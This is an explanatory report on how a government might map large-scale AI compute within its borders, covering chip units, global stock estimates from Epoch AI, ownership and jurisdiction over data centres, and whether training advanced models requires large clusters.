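# Mapping a country's large-scale AI compute as a basis for governance

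## What large-scale AI compute is and why governments want to locate it

AI compute is the specialised hardware that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the processing capacity it supplies. The largest concentrations are in data centres, so they have an address, an electricity supply and an owner. A compute map records where the hardware is within a country, how much there is, and who owns, operates and uses it. Governments want this information for purposes ranging from planning the electricity grid to overseeing the most capable AI systems.

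### Chips, clusters and data centres

The basic component of large-scale AI compute is the accelerator, or AI chip, which does the parallel arithmetic of AI far faster than a general-purpose processor. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Several accelerators share a server, several servers fill a rack, and network switches connect the racks. A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run.

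A data centre houses the cluster. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, distinguishes the computer hardware from the supporting infrastructure: transformers, batteries, diesel generators, cooling plant, network links and physical security. It reports that the hardware uses 70 to 90 per cent of the electricity and cooling uses most of the rest. One data centre may hold several clusters, but most hold no large AI cluster because the industry's main business is ordinary internet services such as banking, web browsing and video streaming.

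A supercomputer is a large cluster that works as a single system on demanding calculations. The term has no exact definition, and Pilz and Heim suggest "AI supercomputer" for the biggest AI clusters, those able to train a GPT-4-class model. The Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, has come out twice a year for decades, but it is a poor guide to AI compute. Only 27 new systems entered the November 2026 edition, the lowest turnover in the list's history, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The list's organisers put this down to a shortage of components, which the hyperscalers are buying up. Hyperscalers are the few companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that own data centres on the largest scale.

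Developers use these machines for two kinds of work. Training creates or improves a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model for its users, often in many copies at once. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, but inference for hundreds of millions of users also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than large training runs. The same chips can switch between training and inference, so a chip count shows a company's capacity but not how the company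 uses it.

### The units

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, usually a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. Multiplying speed by time gives the size of the job, so a cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for a day of 86,400 seconds performs about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

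AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, so researchers convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100e. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.3 H100e.

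H100e is based on rated operations, but what a fleet delivers also depends on memory, the links between chips, and software, which matter more for some work than for other work. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with a lot of text in memory) grew 4.6-fold, while rated operations grew only 2.6-fold. A Russian-language report on that work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that one of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips has eight times the modelled inference capacity of the older H200, a far larger gap than their rated operations suggest. However, when Epoch AI checked the inference index against a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. H100e remains the better-established unit, but two countries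 with equal totals could differ considerably in how many users they can serve.

Outsiders often know only a site's electrical capacity, in megawatts (MW), because operators hardly ever publish the speed of their hardware, but they can use that capacity to estimate the number of chips. An Nvidia server with eight H100s has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts, so a 20 MW data centre, a typical new one in 2023, could host 20,000 ÷ 10.2 × 8, or about 16,000 H100s. Pilz and Heim call this a simplified estimate. Epoch AI assumes instead that a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips. At 700 watts per H100, that gives about 14,300, which is close enough to the first estimate for most purposes.

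However, the conversion between power and compute goes out of date because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. OpenAI's capacity rose nine- to tenfold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold over the same two years, to about 1.7 million H100e. A map that lists only megawatts will show an old site and a new one with the same power as equal, even though the new one may have nearly twice the compute.

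### Why the number and size of buildings mislead

Data centres are easy to count, but a government learns little about AI from the count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 in the United States. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of at least 0.1 MW worldwide, of which only 335 to 1,325 had more than 10 MW. They thought only a small fraction of these larger sites held sizeable AI clusters.

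AI sites vary widely in computing capacity. ITPro reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 of the largest, with a total of 15.8 million H100e. Two of them, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, had 2.1 million, or 13 per cent of the total. The other 94 averaged about a seventh as much capacity per site as those two.

Floor area is also a poor measure of AI compute. A large data centre covers 10,000 to 100,000 square metres, much like other industrial buildings, and the same hall can hold racks of storage or racks of accelerators. Pilz and Heim note that even a specialist has trouble telling an AI cluster from a general-purpose one without knowing which hardware is inside. Computing capacity can also change while floor area stays the same. On the rated figures in Epoch AI's table of chips, an operator who replaced A100s with H100s on the same power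 budget would get about 1.8 times the operations from the same building.

### The size of the world stock

The best public global figures are based on sales. Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a total of roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, up from about 12 million in the middle of that year. Epoch AI's newest finding, from 18 November 2026, is that rated operations grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100e by mid-2026. This is an inference from two Epoch AI figures and carries the error of both. Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

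Some published figures are lower because they are older. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates from January, and Stanford HAI reported 17.1 million.

The total also includes delivered chips, some of which have not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Even a complete map of working clusters should therefore show less compute than sales figures do.

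Growth at this pace limits how long a survey stays useful. If the stock multiplies by 2.6 in a year, about 60 per cent of the world's compute at the end of that year was added during it. New sites also quickly outgrow old ones. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Why compute lends itself to governance

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to produce a model's trained weights. Of these, only compute is physical. The others are information, which can be copied at almost no cost and used by one person without leaving less for anyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the standard statement of the case for governing AI through compute, builds on this contrast and names four properties that make compute a practical point of intervention.

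Large-scale AI compute is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a big building with a heavy power supply. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, whereas a government that wanted to withdraw a published algorithm or leaked weights would have to find every copy. It is also quantifiable, because chips come in known models with known speeds, so an inspector can count them and estimate what they can do. No comparable measure exists for the worth of an algorithm. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. A single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute.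 A government that wants to know where chips go can therefore start by asking very few sellers.

These properties are real, but a national map can't rely on all of them equally. An outsider can detect a large building with a substation but, as Pilz and Heim's difficulty with look-alike clusters shows, can't easily tell whether it holds AI compute. An operator with an inventory can easily quantify its compute, while everyone else has to rely on the kind of estimate described above, with errors of 50%. Concentration helps most at the point of sale, and less once a chip has passed through a server maker, a cloud company and a tenant.

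Sastry and colleagues caution that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and some specialised models are dangerous without needing much compute. They also warn that monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets or concentrate power, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from any scheme. They still see three uses for compute policy: visibility into who is developing what, allocation of resources towards beneficial projects, and enforcement of rules. A map helps with visibility, but allocation and enforcement also require money or legal powers.

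### Different purposes, different data

A ministry planning public access and investment wants to know whether the country's universities, start-ups and public services can get the compute they need, and whether the state should build or subsidise more. It needs figures on the capacity open to domestic users, prices, waiting times, and how far the country depends on foreign suppliers. A very large cluster that one company reserves for itself matters little for this purpose, even if it is located in the country.

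Electricity planners are concerned with load. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of AI compute worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of the state of New York. A grid operator has to know how many megawatts each site will take, at which connection point and from what date. It doesn't need to know the chip model or the tenant's name, because a hall of video servers matters as much to its planning as a hall of accelerators drawing the same power.

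Oversight of advanced AI requires the most information. To learn which companies could train a system near the frontier of capability, a regulator needs to know the number and type of accelerators, which of them share a fast network, and who can use them. If two sites each draw 100 MW, but one holds a single cluster controlled by one developer and the other houses forty unrelated tenants, a grid operator can treat them alike but a regulator of advanced AI can't. Unlike the other purposes, this one also rests on a contested argument that concentrations of compute show which organisations can train such systems.

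When governments first took up the subject, they had little data or guidance for any of these purposes. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published the first guide for states that wanted to assess their own position, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. It stated that "no country today has data on, or a targeted plan for" its national AI compute. Elsewhere in the summary the OECD wrote "sufficient data", which is more believable because the report also reviews existing indicators and proxies. The blueprint groups the questions for a national plan under capacity (what is available and how much of it is in use), effectiveness (skills, policy, innovation and access) and resilience (security, sovereignty and sustainability). Because it is a guide to economic planning,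 a government that followed it would learn more about shortages than about who could train a frontier model.

The world totals researchers have since compiled fill only part of the gap, because a chip's sale does not determine where it ends up. As of early 2026, Epoch AI's ownership data did not cover which country each chip was in, and Epoch AI noted that American companies often build abroad. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The rest is in other countries, and their governments have to look at the sites to find out how much each country has.

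## Host country, owner, operator and user of AI compute

A cluster's location alone does not determine which company controls it or which government can regulate it. The chips may belong to a foreign company that pays a second company to run the site and rents the capacity to a third. Each company must obey the laws of both its home country and the host country. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier maps of AI infrastructure and found that they often assumed a data centre was controlled by the country where it was located.

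### The parties to a cluster

The host country is the country where the cluster is located. The owner is the company that holds title to the accelerators, and it does not have to own the building. Under colocation, one company supplies the building, power and cooling, and its tenants own the machines.

The operator keeps the cluster running. Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it either runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it. These two roles give a company different information. A colocation provider knows how much power a tenant draws and can cut it off, but it may not know who is logging in to the tenant's machines. A cloud provider has its customers' account and billing records, so it knows who rented how many chips and for how long.

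The user trains or runs models on the cluster. Some users own their chips, but many rent capacity, sometimes from another continent.

A government can have legal power over any of these parties, on more than one ground. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct that takes place in its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several governments can therefore have a valid claim to jurisdiction over the same cluster.

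When Meta trains a model on its own chips at its own site in the United States, one company is owner, operator and user, and its home country is also the host. In Kenya the roles are split. According to a 2025 New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, Microsoft is building a data centre there with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up developing a language model for African languages, rents computing power from data centres outside Africa. A map of compute on Kenyan soil would include the Microsoft site, whoever its customers are, but leave out the machines Qhala rents.

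### Owners and users in Epoch AI's data

Ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Their 2025 share comes to about 14 million H100e, based on Epoch AI's total of roughly 20 million.

These shares come from *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that tracks major buyers' purchases from 2022 and covers the same five chip suppliers as Epoch AI's sales figures. Epoch AI adds up the five hyperscalers' holdings each quarter and divides by the world total. It warns that the data omit some owners and are weaker before 2023. It starts the comparison in 2024 because it has tracked Google's TPUs only since 2023. An error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales would affect both the hyperscalers' holdings and the world total, so the share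 is probably more reliable than the chip counts used to calculate it. Chips missing from the world total would make the hyperscalers' share too high, unless the hyperscalers own them.

A second dataset, *AI Chip Users*, estimates how much compute five frontier developers use. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. The estimates are for December 2025 and cover research, training and inference together. The last column shows where the hardware comes from.

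| Developer | Compute in use, median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent company |
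| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips. The median estimates of the two developers' compute add up to about 2.9 million H100e, or nearly 15 per cent of the world stock at the time. A register of owners would list almost all of this compute under the cloud companies, so a regulator who relied on it to find the leading developers would miss two of the top three.

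The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, roughly 30 per cent of all chips delivered. Their share of the chips running was higher, between 38 and 51 per cent under Epoch AI's two assumptions about installation time. Much of the rest belonged to the same hyperscalers, which also rent chips to other customers and use them for their own products.

Epoch AI bases the estimates on developers' statements about their power capacity where these exist, and supplements them with financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over several years. The estimates are least certain for the two laboratories inside larger companies. The upper end of the interval is about 2.5 times the lower end for Google DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta Superintelligence Labs, against 1.7 for OpenAI. Epoch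 AI can estimate how many chips Google and Meta own, but outsiders can't easily tell how each company divides them between its frontier laboratory, its other AI products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers. A national register that listed Google as both owner and user wouldn't show this division either, unless the government asked Google how it allocates its chips.

The intervals also limit how far the ranking can be trusted. Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an estimation error. It is far more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, although their intervals also overlap, between 1.25 and 1.72 million H100e. That confidence is compatible with the overlap if the main errors would raise or lower both companies' figures together, as a mistake in converting megawatts into chips would.

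The users of a data centre can change while its chips stay in place. SpaceX built its data centres for its own AI work but now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with it. A 2025 record listing SpaceX as owner, operator and sole user would now be wrong about the user, even though the machines are the same. Total spending on compute also changes quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

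### Three levels of "compute sovereignty"

Governments that worry about depending on foreign compute often say they want "compute sovereignty", but they use the phrase to mean several things. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides it into three questions: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the vendors of the chips inside are. The paper answers all three with a census of nine public cloud companies, three American, three Chinese and three European, which together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. The figures for late 2024 come from the companies' own lists of cloud regions, which are groups of large, interconnected data centres.

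Most countries have no AI compute at the first level, territory. The census found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which offered accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. These 132 were in 33 countries (32 in early press reports). Of those countries, 24 had hardware suited to training and nine had hardware suited only to inference. The European Union had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

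The three are less equal than these numbers suggest, because the count gives a small region the same weight as a huge one. The United States had 20 per cent of the AI regions but, by an Epoch AI estimate that Understanding AI cites, more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. The census also covers only capacity that the public can rent, so it leaves out clusters that companies keep for themselves. It is better evidence of which countries have some AI compute for rent than of how much compute each has.

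The second level is the provider's nationality. American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to the article in the NZ Herald. Europe was therefore far behind on this measure, although it led narrowly on territory. Outside the United States, American companies ran 63 of the 106 regions, or about 59 per cent.

From this point of view, Hawkins and colleagues reserve the highest level of sovereignty for countries where domestic cloud companies have data centres. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. They acknowledge that this result depends partly on which companies they chose. The census covers nine American, Chinese and European providers, so a Japanese or Indian one could not appear in it, and a country's absence from the list doesn't prove that it lacks its own cloud industry.

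The third level is the chip vendor's nationality. *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (Keegan, 2025) reports the study's finding that American companies supplied 95.5 per cent of the accelerators. Only the United States and China host accelerators from domestic suppliers. Chinese cloud companies also relied on American designs abroad. Of the 19 AI regions they ran outside China, 16 used Nvidia chips, which the companies had bought before US restrictions stopped them. In a third country, such a region has a Chinese provider and an American chip vendor, both foreign to the host.

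A Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips that American vendors design. A government could add a level for fabrication, beyond the vendor's nationality, and the United States would look much less self-sufficient on that level.

The right level depends on the purpose. Hawkins and colleagues argue that attracting data centres makes a country's supply of compute more secure but increases demand for energy, water and land. A government worried about a foreign cloud company withdrawing its service needs to know the provider's nationality, and one worried about export restrictions needs to know the vendor's. Some policies combine levels. Tech Policy Press describes four tiers of sovereignty in the European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, with more European ownership and localisation required for more sensitive infrastructure.

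### How far a foreign government can reach

The case for mapping compute by territory is that a government can enforce its rules on its own soil. Discussing an earlier census of cloud compute, Lehdonvirta told TIME that if the infrastructure is "on your territory, then you can enforce compliance". The host government can send inspectors, withdraw a permit or cut off the electricity. A foreign government would need the host's consent to do any of these things there.

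Richardson and colleagues object that governments other than the host's can also claim authority over a data centre. A company that operates a data centre abroad remains a national of its home state, which can give it orders. They call this a jurisdictional hook, a legal basis for a government to claim authority over something otherwise outside its jurisdiction. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to comply with government requests for data, wherever the data are stored. If a country builds a data centre at home to escape foreign control but hires an American company to run it, the US government has such a hook.

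To estimate how often this happens, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Because few projects disclosed their number of chips, they used investment as a stand-in for compute.

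American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value was 56 per cent. Chinese companies' share of the value was 5 per cent across all projects and close to zero for AI projects. American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Outside the United States and China, domestic operators accounted for 11 per cent of the total value.

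The paper then estimates the worldwide reach of US law. It takes 54 per cent as the share of world computing capacity inside the United States, from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. To this it adds the American-operated share of the remaining 46 per cent:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The United States could therefore have a legal claim over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity, or 80 per cent with the figure for AI projects.

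The weakest part of the estimate is the missing data on operators. Richardson and colleagues could identify no operator for 36 per cent of the investment, partly because many planned projects had not announced one. They assumed that none of these operators would be American when they calculated the 76 per cent figure. If American companies turned out to operate 75 per cent of this investment, as they do of the investment with identified operators, the total would be just under 89 per cent. However, the dataset covers China poorly, because China publishes little about its data centres. Since these seldom have American operators, Richardson and colleagues warn that the 76 per cent figure could be too high.

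Two other choices affect the result. The standard search question was about "sovereign compute projects", so the sample may over-represent projects that governments or the press present as national. The 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, which are used for much besides AI. Replacing it with Epoch AI's 70 per cent for AI compute, and keeping the 56 per cent for foreign AI projects, gives about 87 per cent. This calculation combines two datasets with different methods, but it suggests that the original estimate is not obviously too high for AI.

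Both the census and the investment data support the finding that American companies run roughly half or more of the publicly known capacity outside the United States. The two sources differ much more on China. As operators, Chinese companies accounted for 30 per cent of the AI regions in the census but only 5 per cent of the investment in the other dataset. Gaps in the Chinese data probably explain much of the difference.

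A hook is also weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues say that whether a government's claim has any effect depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. The best-known American laws on the subject, the CLOUD Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, deal with data. According to TechRadar's *Who really controls your data*, they let US courts and agencies require American companies to give access to data relevant to an investigation, even if the companies store it abroad. These powers could help the US government establish what a customer had been doing on a cluster in Norway, but it would need some other law to limit the number of chips the customer may use or to stop a training run.

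US action against a company can still affect people abroad quickly. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch". The order applied to a model rather than a data centre, but it relied on the same kind of legal power over a company.

The objection therefore refutes the idea that a host country has sole authority over its compute, but it doesn't show that the operator's home government has more authority than the host. A map that serves regulation has to record the compute's location and the nationality of its operator and any parent company.

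### A Malaysian site with a Chinese-owned tenant

Clusters in Southeast Asia are the most likely to have an owner, operator or user from outside the host country, because American and Chinese companies are both building data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. For example, a Singaporean company might operate a cluster in Malaysia, own its Nvidia accelerators, and rent all of them to a tenant that is registered in Singapore but has a Chinese parent company.

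The table shows how the general principles of territory and nationality would apply to the hypothetical example. Each government's practical powers would depend on its own statutes.

| Government | Its connection | What it could see | What it could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Host of the site | The building, its power use, the imported equipment and the name of the operator | Inspection, a halt to work, or disconnection from the grid |
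| Singapore | Home of the operator and of the tenant's registered company | The chip inventory, the rental contract, the payments and the hours of use | The operator to keep and hand over records or to stop serving the tenant |
| United States | Home of the chip designer | The sale to the operator and the declared destination | Nvidia to refuse further sales or to sell only on conditions |
| China | Home of the tenant's parent | The purpose of the work, the data and the finished model | The parent to hand over information or to have the tenant stop |

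Malaysia has the most direct physical power over the servers and possibly the least knowledge of who uses them. Its officials can enter the data hall and count the servers, but they can't identify the customer that way. If they ask the operator, it may name a Singaporean company, and they would then have to trace that company's ownership to find the Chinese parent. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules are relevant to this problem.

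Singapore could gather the most information about the cluster. The operator knows how many accelerators it has, how they connect and who pays for them, and the company register may help to trace the tenant's owners. The operator's usage records would show a large job running on most of the chips for three months, which looks like training, but not necessarily what the model was for. The tenant and its parent have that information, so China could obtain it most easily.

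The US government has a weaker position here than the chips' American origin might suggest. Richardson and colleagues consider export controls its most far-reaching instrument, and governments do use access to chips as a bargaining tool. According to the NZ Herald, the Biden administration agreed to let an Emirati company have AI technology from Nvidia and Microsoft on condition that it excluded Chinese technology. However, refusing future sales does not remove chips already installed in a Malaysian data hall. For installed hardware, Richardson and colleagues see American operators as a complement to export controls, but this cluster has no American operator. Unless the US rule on remote access covers the tenant's rental, Washington would have to persuade Singapore or Malaysia to act.

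If Microsoft replaced the Singaporean operator, the site, chips and tenant would stay the same, and so would Malaysia's entries in any territorial map. But the operator would now be an American company, so the US government could demand records from it and, with a suitable law, order it to end the contract. Singapore would lose its authority over the operator and keep only its authority over the tenant's registered company.

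Ownership of the chips matters too. If the tenant bought the accelerators itself and took only space and power from the Singaporean company, under colocation, the operator would know much less about them, since it would no longer sell computing time and might never see how the tenant used them. Nvidia's customer would also be a company under Chinese control, rather than the Singaporean company invoiced in the rental case, and the US government could try to block the sale at the outset.

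Governments may also give conflicting orders. If Singapore tells its operator to cut off the tenant while Malaysia wants the site to keep working, each has a recognised basis for its claim and neither automatically prevails. In practice, the government that wants to stop the work has the advantage, because a cluster is easier to stop than to keep running. Malaysia can end the tenant's work by cutting the power, Singapore by ordering the operator to end the service, and China by telling the parent to abandon the project. None of them can guarantee on its own that the work continues.

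The same accelerators would correctly appear under Malaysia in a map by territory, Singapore in a list of owners or operators, the United States in a count by chip vendor, and China in a list of users by parent company. Governments that combine their figures could therefore count this cluster twice, for example by adding Malaysia's total for compute on its soil to Singapore's total for compute that its companies own.

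## Does training an advanced system require a large cluster?

The case for overseeing advanced AI through a compute map depends on an argument about who is able to build it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a government looking for the organisations that could build the most capable general-purpose systems should first find out which ones have a lot of compute. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Training an advanced AI system takes a very large number of operations.
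2. To finish them in a reasonable time, a developer needs many advanced chips working together.
3. Few parties command that many chips.
4. Governments can find the sites and identify the parties.

Therefore a map of large clusters shows who could train such a system.

The first two premises imply that a large cluster is necessary for training an advanced system, but not that it is sufficient. If they are true, a government can rule out everyone without access to such a cluster, and can conclude only that the rest might be training one of these systems. The fourth premise is about evidence and legal powers. The other three are about how developers make AI systems and who has the hardware, and each is true only within limits.

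### The number of chips in a training run

A long record of data supports the claim that training an advanced system takes a lot of compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Computing speed per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers got most of the growth by spending more and building larger clusters. They had good reason to use more compute, because researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a language model's errors in predicting the next word fall smoothly as its size, data and training compute increase. The laws are less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

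Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Public data on the leading closed models are sparse after early 2025, so larger runs may well have happened since.

A short formula converts the size of a run into a number of chips:

chips = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × seconds)

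Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). That is a realistic length for a training run, since GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

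The table applies the formula to training runs of three sizes. Site power is calculated at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, twice the H100's rated power. The cost is what a developer would pay to rent the chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each, the range in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Site power | Rental cost | Models of roughly this size |
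|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 4.6 MW | $11–21 million | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 46 MW | $105–210 million | Claude Opus 4 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 162,500 | 228 MW | $530 million–1.05 billion | Grok 4 |

The models in the last column are only approximate matches. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, similar to GPT-4, and labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Estimates for the largest models of 2026 are mostly guesswork. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 420,000 H100s and 590 MW.

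The results depend heavily on the assumed utilisation. Denain and Wu use 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training, on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At 15 per cent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 87,000 chips instead of 32,500. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the model spends much of that phase generating text. Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the number of chips needed. Denain and Wu rate 8-bit operations at about one and a half times the speed of 16-bit operations, which would cut the number of chips by a third. A regulator should therefore expect the formula to be wrong by a factor of two or three.

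A developer could also use fewer chips and train for longer. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take almost ten months, one of 10^26 would take eight years, and one the size of Grok 4's would take forty. Nobody has a reason to start an eight-year run while training methods are improving. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a developer who waited three years to start could then get the same result in under four months. A "reasonable time" in the second premise therefore means up to about a year, because waiting to start is better than training for much longer than that.

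The first two premises hold well for the largest runs. They are much weaker for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which was frontier scale in 2023 and would use less than a quarter of a typical 20 MW data centre of that year. Lee calculates that a single Microsoft site, Fairwater Atlanta, could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month in late 2025. Splitting a run across several sites lets each site be smaller, but the developer still needs about as many chips in total.

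### The falling cost of a given capability

The formula uses a fixed number of operations, but a regulator cares about what the finished system can do. Developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, because algorithms and training data improve. This is the most serious objection to the first premise, and how strong it is depends on how fast the requirement falls.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from test results. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by fitting a statistical model to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

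C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the comparison isolates its effect. The average value of k was 0.168. They could then calculate b for each frontier model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A higher b lets a developer reach the same C with a smaller F, and the compute required falls each year by a factor of

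exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this estimate runs from 1, which would mean no decline, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models. The first two generations of Llama imply that requirements fall about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, which may be false.

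The same data suggest that compute still matters a great deal. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and improved methods would have delivered about 0.3 units of that with no increase in compute. Larger training runs presumably account for most of the rest. On these numbers, a developer that kept using the same cluster would advance at a little over half the speed of the frontier.

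MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a much faster decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. For each level of capability, its analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. An average of the slopes, weighted by the analyst's judgement, gives a 60-fold fall each year, while the median slope gives 16-fold. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

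These numbers include post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or problem-solver. An earlier, widely cited estimate of threefold a year (Ho et al., 2024) covered only the first phase of training, and only up to 2023. Part of the gap between 3 and 60 therefore comes from measuring different things.

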